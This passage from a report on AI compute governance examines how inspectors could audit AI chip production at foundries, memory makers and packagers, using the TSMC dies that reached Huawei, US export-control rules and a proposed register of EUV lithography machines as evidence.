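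An international body might ease the fear that inspectors would steal secrets. Baker and colleagues expect governments to trust a third party more readily, though it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. They also suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries. Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent inspections, since the IAEA has inspected nuclear plants there for decades although Taiwan is not a member. But TSMC's production methods are among the most valuable industrial secrets in the world, and the United States has spent years trying to keep advanced chipmaking out of China. Better instruments would do little to ease the concern about theft, which is the least technical of the objections.

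An audit of new production would miss the chips sold before it began, and their number grows each year. In 2023, Shavit wrote of hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold. A year later, Scher and Thiergart put the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions, and Epoch AI's figure is now 20.2 million. The definitions differ, but those differences are far too small to explain the growth. The MIRI draft would give governments 120 days to find and register existing chips in all but the smallest clusters. The plants' old production and shipping records could help governments check that count.

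Older chips lose importance as newer ones arrive. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every nine months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for sales, chips made before the audit would provide a quarter of it after 18 months and about 6 per cent after three years. An agreement that capped production would slow this decline, and the stricter the cap, the longer old chips would matter. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that developers are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware in one training run. An evader could add old, unregistered chips to a run on registered ones and so exceed a legal limit.

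Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability, so an agreement would have to control smaller and smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking chips at the source would be less affected by this than searching for hidden data centres, because inspectors follow each chip however small the controlled groups are. They concede that thefts in transit become easier when a violator needs fewer chips.

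As the number of chips that counts as a violation falls, the number of checks needed rises in proportion, as the table above shows. If 1,000 chips were enough for a violation, inspectors would need 46,500 checks, which is still manageable. At 100 chips they would need 465,000, more than three times Baker's guess for the number of items in the IAEA's annual inventories. The material balance becomes inadequate at a much higher threshold. Even with an excellent yield figure, the example in the previous section could reliably detect only diversions of about 22,000 accelerators or more. If the limit fell to 1,000 chips, a plant could divert enough for several violations while its totals still agreed within any reasonable margin. Inspectors would then have to rely on serial numbers and custody records that account for every chip, which are among the parts of the audit that no government has tried.

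## Existing checks on foundries and packagers, and how they failed

No government counts AI chips at the plants, but US export law already requires foundries and packagers to check and report on certain orders to keep advanced chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, tightened these requirements in 2025 after they failed to stop probably more than two million accelerator dies made by TSMC from reaching Huawei, a company TSMC was not allowed to supply.

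### The dies that reached Huawei

In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS extended US export controls to any chip that a foundry made for Huawei with American technology or equipment. TSMC uses American equipment, so it needed a licence to make Huawei's processors. According to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*, citing a Reuters report based on two unnamed people, Huawei then gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which took them to TSMC. Sophgo has denied any link to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

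The case came to light when an outside research firm, TechInsights, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC then informed the US and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, whose chips reportedly matched the one in the accelerator, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*.

By then Huawei had a large stock of dies. Government officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis later estimated more than 2.9 million, a figure quoted in Podcast Pipeline's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). The two estimates are compatible because the officials gave only a minimum. The 910B uses one die and its successor, the 910C, uses two, so 2.9 million dies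 would make 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs, before packaging losses. Epoch AI expects Huawei's newest design, the Ascend 950, to depend much more on dies made in China.

Public accounts of the case don't describe what TSMC asked Sophgo before accepting the order. The official guidance at the time was weak. Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat a product as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and contained HBM. A foundry that saw this warning sign had to investigate before shipping. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the bureau acknowledged several gaps in that test:

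- A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the legal performance limit.
- A foundry that shipped unpackaged dies couldn't be sure what the customer would later combine them with.
- Contracts could forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge even from the file.

For smaller chips, then, a foundry had little official guidance for checking what its customer told it.

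Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. The maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion penalty would imply illegal sales of at least $500 million. There has been no reliable report since then that TSMC paid a fine. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

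A wafer count at TSMC's fabs would not have exposed the scheme by itself. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that TSMC hid production, so its declared output would probably have matched the inspectors' count. The false information was about who really owned the chip, and perhaps what it was for.

Random inspection of wafers would have had a better chance of finding the dies. Each die measured about 665 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer. Two to three million dies would therefore fill at least 25,000 to 36,000 wafers. If these made up 1 per cent of the wafers TSMC had declared as other products, the 230 random checks from the previous section would have had a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. Inspectors would still have had to recognise the chip. Tom's Hardware reports that it closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the ban, so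 TSMC already had a design to compare it with.

Custody records would have been the strongest check. Under Shavit's scheme, Sophgo would have signed for every die and had to show where it went. Inspectors would not have needed to prove a link to Huawei, because Sophgo could not have shown them two million dies that another company had already built into accelerators. But the inspectors would have had to visit Sophgo's warehouses and packagers, some of them presumably in China, where the Congressional Research Service says BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed buyers.

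### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded mainly with the foundry due diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025 and required compliance from 31 January. The rule covers foundries and contract packagers (OSATs). Under it, BIS presumes that any logic chip made at the 16 or 14 nm node or newer is a restricted data-centre chip, whatever the customer calls it. BIS based the test on the node because a foundry always knows which process it used.

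The rule as first issued gave companies several ways to overcome the presumption:

| Route | Who vouches for the chip | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | The designer | A US government committee's earlier review of the company |
| Authorised designer, not yet approved | The designer, after vetting by the foundry | A vetting form and quarterly reports to BIS |
| Packaging by the foundry, outside China | The foundry | A transistor count below the limit |
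| Packaging by an approved OSAT | The OSAT, which confirms the count to the foundry | A transistor count below the limit |

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. Companies estimate the count by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density of its process, then adding the results. This can overstate the true number, but it uses two figures that a foundry can check without opening the design file. Adding up the dies stops a customer from staying under the limit by splitting one large processor into several small ones, as long as the packager reports all of them.

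HBM matters to the test only from 2027, when the limit for packages without it rises to 35 billion transistors. That limit rises again to 40 billion in 2029, while the limit for packages with HBM stays at 30 billion. The increases let ordinary chips become denser without needing a licence. Apple's A17 Pro phone processor, with 19 billion transistors, is well under the limit, while Nvidia's B300, with 208 billion, is far over it.

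Sophgo's order would have failed this test. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, so a die of 665 square millimetres would have an estimated 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. TSMC would have needed a licence unless BIS had approved Sophgo or Sophgo had qualified as an authorised designer.

The vetting forms and quarterly reports are the nearest thing in current law to the declarations an audit would require. Foundries submit them so that BIS can watch newer customers, who pose a higher risk. But the reports don't add up to a world total, because the rule doesn't require an equivalent count of chips for established customers. It also doesn't provide for inspectors to compare the paperwork with wafers or machines. And the reports go to one government, which keeps them confidential, so they could not reassure China or anyone else about how many chips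 were made.

### A rule without its licence requirement

The foundry rule determines which chips count as restricted, but a separate rule determines when those chips need a licence. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes how BIS issued the foundry rule together with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for restricted chips worldwide. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left it unclear whether a foundry needed a licence to send presumed-restricted chips to an unvetted company in, say, Singapore or Malaysia.

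BIS continued to administer parts of the foundry rule. In April 2026 it gave designers more time to apply for approval, until 31 December, which suggests the rule was still in effect (BIS, 2026). At the end of May it confirmed that companies with headquarters in China need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). That guidance did not mention foundries.

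Members of both parties pressed BIS on the gap. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the United States was again in the position that had let Huawei obtain its dies. The head of BIS had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would still be illegal. Warren replied that he had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement, which was supposed to stop such a sale in advance. She also asked for all quarterly reports and vetting forms that foundries had filed since May 2025.

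In August, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS, asking it to make clear that the rule remained in effect and to say whether it had found any diversion because companies were not observing it (Moolenaar, 2026). The two letters show that leading members of the committees overseeing BIS could not tell whether its main check on foundries was working, though they do not prove that a foundry supplied another front company during this period.

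A new rule settled part of the question on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry rule's presumption and narrows the ways to overcome it. For a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised, the remaining options depend on where the company and its ultimate parent are based. The foundry rule is therefore in force in a stricter form, though BIS is taking public comments until January 2027 and could still change it.

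The new rule mainly targets the packager's confirmation that a chip falls outside export controls. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) reports that some Chinese companies had obtained such confirmations from independent packaging and testing firms, then received the chips without a licence. Under the new rule, a foundry can no longer assume a chip's performance from the customer's specifications, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the aim as stopping Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in other countries.

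By the day the rule took effect, the Financial Times had reported that the two largest foundries, Samsung and TSMC, had told Chinese customers they would pause some shipments until they had US licences. It named Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung customers, but could not establish how many chips were affected. This is good evidence that, because so few companies can make these chips, a government that can influence them can change what they ship within days.

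The pause also affected chips unrelated to AI accelerators. Chinese phone companies could previously avoid the licence requirement by showing that a chip was not for AI. 박 quotes an industry source who expects the US government to approve phone chips but fears serious production delays in the meantime. An audit that investigated every chip at 16 nm or newer would face similar complaints, so it would need a quick way to clear the small dies that make up most of a fab's output.

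The new rule may still leave a gap. Licence requirements based on destination, which used to apply worldwide, now cover only China and the other countries on older US control lists, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. If a front company set up elsewhere and hid its Chinese parent, the foundry might not realise that it needed a licence. An audit would be less vulnerable to this deception, because inspectors would record every accelerator, whatever its buyer or destination.

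### Controls on memory

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) first restricted HBM six weeks before the foundry rule. Companies now need a licence to send HBM to China if a stack's bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Every type of HBM in production at the time exceeded that limit. A fast HBM3E stack, for example, moves 1,200 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or about 10 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The controls also cover stacks made in South Korea, because the memory makers use American technology and equipment.

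BIS announced the controls on 2 December 2024 but didn't require companies to comply until 31 December. Samsung could therefore legally ship the seven million stacks it is thought to have sent to Chinese stockpilers that month. SemiAnalysis, as quoted by Podcast Pipeline, estimates that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks to China in total, so the December shipments made up more than 60 per cent. A treaty could prevent a similar rush by requiring memory makers to record every sale from the day negotiations become public, or by counting buyers' existing stacks towards any later limit.

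The memory and logic estimates agree closely. The 910B and the 910C both use four stacks for each logic die, so 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million stacks, almost exactly what Samsung is said to have supplied. The match is partly luck, since both numbers are estimates from the same firm and Huawei was not the only Chinese company buying HBM. But it shows how a material balance could have revealed the TSMC dies earlier. The 4.4 million stacks that had reached China before December were enough for 1.1 million Ascend dies. Inspectors with the memory makers' sales records would have asked which logic dies those stacks were for, and the declared production of Chinese designers might not have accounted for the stacks.

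Teardowns have since confirmed that Huawei used foreign memory. TechInsights found older HBM2E stacks from Samsung and SK hynix in Huawei's 910C, alongside dies made by TSMC, according to Particle News' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both memory makers say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, so the stacks must have come through other buyers or from old inventory. A teardown can't show which, but serial numbers on the stacks, linked to each sale, could have identified the first buyer.

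HBM can also enter China inside other products. Much of this trade is legal, because the rules treat a stack joined to a processor as part of that processor. Nvidia's H20, which BIS allowed it to sell in China again in August 2025, uses a type of HBM that companies can't send there separately without a licence. SemiAnalysis has alleged that some Samsung stacks also reached China mounted beside cheap processors, which would have put them outside the control on separate stacks. There is much less evidence for this than for the TSMC dies. An audit at the packaging plants would have a good chance of catching this practice, because inspectors who recorded the logic dies and memory stacks in each package would notice expensive memory joined to a processor that had little use for it.

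### Testing and certificates for the H200

In January 2026, the US government allowed more powerful chips into China, with conditions that resemble parts of an audit. BIS had previously refused licences by default for chips like Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It now considers applications for chips at or below that level case by case, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

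Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm their performance. The applicant must also report the processor's computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power. The laboratory test is the only check in this section that requires an outsider to handle the hardware between the factory and the buyer. It addresses the problem BIS had identified at foundries, where officials had to rely on a customer's description. The laboratory would also be a convenient place to count chips and record serial numbers, since every type of chip sold to China under the rule must be tested there.

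The test can't show what happens after the chips arrive, so BIS relies on promises from the buyer. Applicants must describe the buyer's physical security and submit its procedures for keeping out unauthorised remote users. They must also name remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The rule also caps exports of a product to China and Macau at half of what the company has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The exporter must certify that production for China won't use "global foundry capacity" that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users (Federal Register, 2026).

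The cap is fairly easy to check against the seller's shipping records, as long as the US customers keep the chips in the country. The foundry certificate is much harder to verify. A chip designer knows its own orders but can't see how TSMC would otherwise have used the same machines. TSMC keeps its allocation secret and often moves equipment between nodes, so neither Nvidia nor BIS can easily determine what the Chinese order displaced. Inspectors with access to TSMC's production schedule could at least compare the plans before and after the order.

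The certificate also covers only foundry capacity, which is one of several inputs that limit supply. HBM was scarce throughout 2026, and each H200 uses six stacks of it. An exporter could use idle 5 nm capacity and truthfully certify that it had taken no foundry capacity from American customers, while using memory that would have gone into newer chips for those customers. A separate promise that US customers will face no delay partly covers this, but proving that the exporter kept it would again require records from the memory makers.

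It was unclear at first how much the rule would matter. Chinese customs officers had reportedly stopped clearing H200s when the rule took effect, and officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary. The US government also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on covered chips that enter the United States but are not for use there, so sellers who send chips through the country for testing pay the tariff and lose time.

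### After the factory gate

Even a perfect count at the plants would not prevent smuggling, because the chips leave with accurate papers and change hands later. In the most prominent recent case, authorities in Singapore investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and diverting some of them elsewhere for Chinese use. The company denies wrongdoing (Tatlow, *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*, 2026). The affair has renewed the debate over whether Washington does enough to keep such chips from China (PBS News, *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access*, 2026), and Taiwan is planning five-year prison terms for illegal exports of AI servers (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*). A Chinese company can also rent computing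 power abroad without moving any chips. The November 2026 rule therefore requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre providing such companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 Nvidia H100s. Investigators could use records from the plants to see which chips a suspected smuggler had received, but somebody would still have to visit the data centre and read the serial numbers.

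## Finding undeclared production through equipment and materials

Inspectors at declared plants can't count chips made at an undeclared one. But a secret plant would need outside machines and materials, and some of these have so few suppliers that an unexplained purchase could expose the plant. The most revealing purchase would be an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML makes. Tools and materials for memory stacking and packaging are weaker evidence because they have more suppliers and more ordinary uses.

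### EUV lithography machines

ASML (2026) expects to make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to raise that capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and is looking into a further 30 per cent increase in 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 a year. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that each machine costs $300 million to $400 million.

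Buyers wait a long time for EUV machines. In July, ASML (2026) said it had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. By October, it was warning that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in either year (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026), and customers wanted to secure orders as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

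Outsiders already have a fair idea of who gets ASML's machines. Lapedus (2026), in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, reports that the investment bank TD Cowen estimates TSMC could get 38 of the 88 machines it expects ASML to supply in 2027, while TSMC's demand is about 45. Tom's Hardware was able to place one High-NA machine, the newest type, in a particular SK hynix fab in Icheon. A secret buyer would be taking machines from companies that are already short of them and have good reason to ask where they went.

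Delivery would also be hard to hide. According to Patel, ASML builds each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on many planes, and spends many months reassembling and testing it there. The machine then needs constant attention, and ASML's *Our business strategy* describes support teams working around the clock, with some engineers at the machine and others studying its data remotely. ASML therefore knows where its machines are and whether they are running. Parameter (2025) reported that ASML's finance chief ruled out stockpiling as the reason for an expected fall in sales because the machines it had shipped were in chip factories.

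Servicing is an imperfect safeguard. An ASML support engineer in Arizona says local staff resolve about 95 per cent of problems, so a government that won over the local team could probably keep a machine running for a while without help from headquarters. ASML also treats its customers' production data as confidential, so an agreement would have to allow it to report at least each machine's location and whether it was in use.

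### How many machines a fab needs

The number of EUV machines a fab needs depends on how often each wafer passes through one:

machines = wafers a month × EUV passes per wafer ÷ passes one machine can do in a month

Patel estimates that a 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, and that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time. Each machine can therefore make about 49,000 passes a month. AnandTech's *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019* gives an older ASML rule of thumb that is nearly the same, with one machine per EUV layer for every 45,000 or so wafers started each month.

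Other estimates of speed vary widely. MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* gives 220 to 230 wafers an hour for ASML's current standard model. Frederick Chen, in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, infers from a company filing that machines in production run at less than about 50 wafers an hour, perhaps because each exposure needs a lot of light. Chen notes that the filing may be wrong or that the machines may be idle more than expected.

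The table applies these speeds to a 3 nm fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, about 13 per cent of TSMC's estimated 3 nm output in early 2026. It rounds up to whole machines.

| Assumed speed | Passes per machine each month | Machines needed | Share of ASML's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wafers an hour, 80% of the time | 29,000 | 14 | 22% |
| ASML's older rule of thumb | 45,000 | 9 | 14% |
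| 75 wafers an hour, 90% of the time | 49,000 | 9 | 14% |
| 225 wafers an hour, 90% of the time | 148,000 | 3 | 5% |

Nobody could buy nine machines unnoticed from a supplier that makes 65 a year. But a secret programme wouldn't need a fab that large. At the 70 per cent die yield used earlier, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for almost five million accelerators a year, each with two dies the size of the B300's.

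A fab that started 1,000 wafers a month would need only one EUV machine at any of the speeds in the table. If only 20 per cent of its dies worked, it could still supply about 70,000 accelerators a year, seven times the number that Baker treats as enough for a serious violation. One machine is about 1.5 per cent of ASML's output for 2026. Inspectors would therefore have to account for every machine.

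There are few enough EUV machines that a small team could visit all of them every year. Patel estimated in March that chipmakers had 250 to 300, and this year's deliveries should bring the total to between 315 and 365. Working out how many wafers the machines process would be harder, because ASML also sells upgrades, many of them software, that make installed machines more productive.

### Tools for stacking, packaging and inspection

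EUV records would also cover part of the memory supply. Patel estimates that the chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems need about two million EUV passes. The 3 nm wafers account for 1.1 million of these, and DRAM for most of the rest. But Micron made the DRAM for its HBM3E without EUV, so inspectors looking for secret HBM production would need to watch other tools as well.

Those tools come from many more companies. Patel and colleagues identified 28 upstream suppliers for CoWoS and HBM in 2023. The table, based on general industry knowledge, lists the main suppliers of some of the inputs that the fewest companies make.

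| Input | Main suppliers | Contact after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Bonders that stack HBM dies | Hanmi, Hanwha Semitech and SEMES (South Korea); ASMPT (Singapore) | Calibration and spare parts |
| Etch tools for the vertical holes | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan); AMEC and Naura (China) | Servicing and replacement parts |
| Wafer grinders and saws | Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Regular purchases of wheels and blades |
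| Wafer inspection | KLA and Applied Materials (US); Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | Calibration and servicing |
| Inspection of EUV masks with EUV light | Lasertec (Japan) | Servicing |
| Build-up film | Ajinomoto (Japan), which makes nearly all of it | Repeat orders |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo (Japan), which makes most of it | Repeat orders |
| Large package substrates | Ibiden and Shinko (Japan); Unimicron (Taiwan); AT&S (Austria); several others | Repeat orders |

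Apart from ASML, most of these toolmakers report revenue rather than unit sales, so outsiders can't easily tell how many machines they sell. Waiting times are also shorter, and the wait for CoWoS equipment is at most about half that for an EUV machine.

Bonders are a poor warning sign because a small plant needs only a few. The 70,000 accelerators in the example above would use about 565,000 HBM stacks, at eight each. A bonder that takes ten seconds to place a die and works 80 per cent of the time could assemble about 210,000 twelve-die stacks a year, so three would be enough. Bonders also cost far less than lithography machines, and a buyer could say they were for ordinary chips.

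Etch tools are even less specific, since every modern fab uses them to cut many kinds of patterns. A buyer that ordered deep-etching tools, thin-wafer grinders and bonders would be more suspicious than one that ordered only one of these, but inspectors would see the combination only if the suppliers reported to the same body. Grinding wheels and saw blades wear out, so repeat orders for them would suggest that a plant was still running.

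Lasertec's machine, which inspects masks with EUV light, is a better sign of advanced logic production because only companies that use EUV need it. A mask is the stencil that carries the pattern for one layer, and a flaw in it can appear in every die the fab prints. A secret fab could use less sensitive inspection methods, but it would risk missing flaws and losing yield.

### Packaging materials

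The substrate beneath a finished accelerator has a core reinforced with glass cloth, which must expand very little when heated or the package will bend. Thin layers of insulating film on both sides of the core separate the copper wiring. Nittobo makes most of the cloth, and Ajinomoto makes nearly all the film.

A secret plant would use too little material to stand out to an auditor, even with supply this concentrated. If each accelerator needed a substrate 80 millimetres square with 18 layers of film, 70,000 of them would use about 8,000 square metres, a little more than a football pitch. Ajinomoto's film also goes into processors for PCs and servers, so a buyer could divert that much from a legitimate order. Uncured film has to stay cold and has a limited shelf life, so it is harder to stockpile than glass cloth, which keeps much longer.

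Inspectors would learn more from the substrate makers. Each substrate has to match the contacts on a particular chip, so its maker receives a drawing, a size and a quantity from the customer. An order for tens of thousands of very large substrates that matched no declared accelerator would need an explanation. Inspectors could use the maker's own purchases of film and cloth to help check whether it had reported all its orders. Substrates are harder to track, however, because more companies make them, including some in China, and none needs to visit the customer afterwards.

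### Could a government hide a fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret frontier fab today and expect that to hold for some years, but they give no figures. TSMC's first Arizona fab gives a sense of the scale. When the company announced it in 2020, it planned to process 20,000 wafers a month, spend about $12 billion over nine years and create more than 1,600 direct jobs. A fab of that size uses on the order of 100 megawatts of power, while Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot data centres above 10 megawatts when nobody is trying to hide them.

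A fab is harder to keep secret the more people it employs. If each of 1,600 employees independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the fab in a given year, there would be an 80 per cent chance that at least one did. With 200 employees, the chance would be 18 per cent in a year, or 63 per cent over five years. The real chances are unknown, and would be lower where the government punishes leaks severely. Scher and Thiergart think a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult to build, and suggest that whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect one.

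Investigators would have years to find a secret logic fab, since Patel estimates that construction takes two to three years. The government would also have to wait for EUV machines, and its engineers would then have to raise yields without TSMC's experience. The fab's accelerators would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Unless the government hid a memory plant too, it would have to divert hundreds of thousands of HBM stacks from makers that inspectors were already auditing.

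The claim is weaker if the fab doesn't have to be hidden. A government could build it openly and declare that it made older chips for cars or appliances. In satellite images and electricity records, it would look like an ordinary chip plant. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves list fabs among the industrial sites whose steady power use makes hidden data centres hard to identify.

SemiAnalysis has described a state-backed network of fabs around Huawei that was expanding fast and getting round US export controls. The buildings were not secret, but it was hard to prove whom they served and to stop them from buying equipment. Inspectors would have to enter such plants to check whether the machines matched the declared products, which is harder to arrange than a satellite photograph.

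A small production line could also operate inside a research centre. IBM made its first 2 nm test chips at a research site in Albany, New York, in 2021, well before any foundry sold chips at that node. Making a few test chips is much easier than making 70,000 accelerators, but a laboratory with an EUV machine already has the equipment that is hardest to buy.

The evidence supports Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions about secret fabs that use ASML's EUV machines to produce frontier chips in large numbers. It gives much less assurance about a low-volume line at a known site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become more feasible as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, but argue that hidden data centres would become undetectable sooner.

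### A register of critical equipment

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing critical chipmaking tools and components around the world. An international body, perhaps modelled on the nuclear or chemical weapons inspectorates, would coordinate declarations and inspections at toolmakers, component makers and advanced fabs.

Baker describes a similar arrangement in more detail. Toolmakers would account for their most advanced machines, and inspectors would monitor purchases. At suppliers in the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, inspectors might also install cameras and watch the gate.

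Other proposals rely on restricting equipment. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests limiting access to EUV machines and silicon wafers, and watching for the construction of new fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, only two of which included export controls on fab equipment. They think tracking the equipment as well as the chips would become more useful as small fabs became more dangerous.

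A register of EUV machines would be easy to start, since ASML could supply the first version from its delivery and service records. Each entry would need a serial number, an owner, an address and the date of the last service visit. Owners would report any move in advance. The register would also have to cover machines in research centres and machines that had been retired or stripped for parts.

A determined government might try to evade a register of finished machines by assembling an unregistered one from parts. ASML buys about 80 per cent of its materials and components from suppliers. The light source comes from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Tracking these modules as well would make the register far harder to evade.

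### Older machines and new toolmakers

A fab can make fairly advanced chips without EUV. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a longer wavelength, which can't print the finest patterns in one exposure, so the fab splits a pattern across several exposures and lines them up. The extra steps add time and defects. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way, and Chinese fabs now use the method at 7 nm and below, with lower yields.

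DUV machines would be much harder to track. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines, the most capable kind, in 2026. That is twice its figure for EUV machines, and it plans similar growth for both. Nikon of Japan also makes immersion machines. Most go to fabs that make ordinary products, so a purchase alone would be weak evidence of undeclared production. ASML expects China to account for about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, and says the extra demand there comes mainly from makers of logic chips for the domestic market.

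The machines also last a long time, and ASML says almost every lithography system it has ever shipped is still in use. It refurbishes old systems for resale and sold 17 used ones in the first half of 2026. Its sales figures don't include machines that chipmakers sell to each other or through dealers, and independent firms can service many older models. An inspector might therefore find that a machine's last known owner sold it years ago to a company that no longer exists. Many used machines are too old to make advanced chips, so a register could cover only immersion models.

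Chinese toolmakers are the longer-term problem, because a register based on foreign suppliers' records would miss their machines. AMEC and Naura already sell etch tools, but lithography machines have been much harder to develop. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with help from engineers recruited from Western industry. Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* described the machine as a patchwork of parts from different sources and still years from operation. Journalists found out about the project after it had built the machine but before it had made any chips.

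Other Chinese researchers are developing an EUV light source that uses a solid-state laser instead of the carbon dioxide laser that ASML uses. One Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times praised the work but thought it was still a long way from mass production. Patel thinks China may have some EUV machines of its own by the end of the decade. If it does, ASML's records will no longer show where all the world's EUV machines are, and inspectors will need declarations from the Chinese manufacturers and access to their factories.

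## China's separate supply chain, and whether to keep production concentrated

Chinese companies already build AI accelerators without EUV machines. The foundry SMIC makes logic dies, the memory maker CXMT is starting to supply HBM, and several Chinese contractors do the packaging. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, also uses stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts. This second supply chain probably provides less than 5 per cent of the world's new AI computing power, but a count that covers only TSMC, its rivals and the three HBM makers would miss its plants.

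### SMIC and the fabs tied to Huawei

SMIC prints its most advanced chips with DUV machines and repeated exposures. Its newest process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. That puts it between TSMC's 7 nm process, which fits about 90 million, and its 5 nm process, which fits nearly 140 million. The TSMC process that Nvidia chose for Rubin fits 224 million. Analysts who took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 found that it was denser than before but much less efficient than foreign chips, as Lee reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026).

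SMIC doesn't publish its advanced capacity. In 2025 SemiAnalysis gave what it called a conservative estimate for 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The 2026 figure is a third of the number of wafers Wedbush expected TSMC to start each month at 3 nm alone.

SMIC's yields are secret too, though Tom's Hardware puts them well below TSMC's on equivalent nodes. Huawei has responded by shrinking its dies. The Ascend 910C, its best accelerator of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400.

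Even with poor yields, SMIC seems to have enough wafers for Huawei. If Huawei makes 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 with dies only from SMIC, and 30 per cent of the dies and 80 per cent of the packages work, it would need about 9,000 wafers a month, or 15 per cent of SMIC's estimated capacity. Phone chips and other AI designers compete for the rest. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. That may be true for small designers with no priority at SMIC, but it doesn't mean that logic is scarcer than memory.

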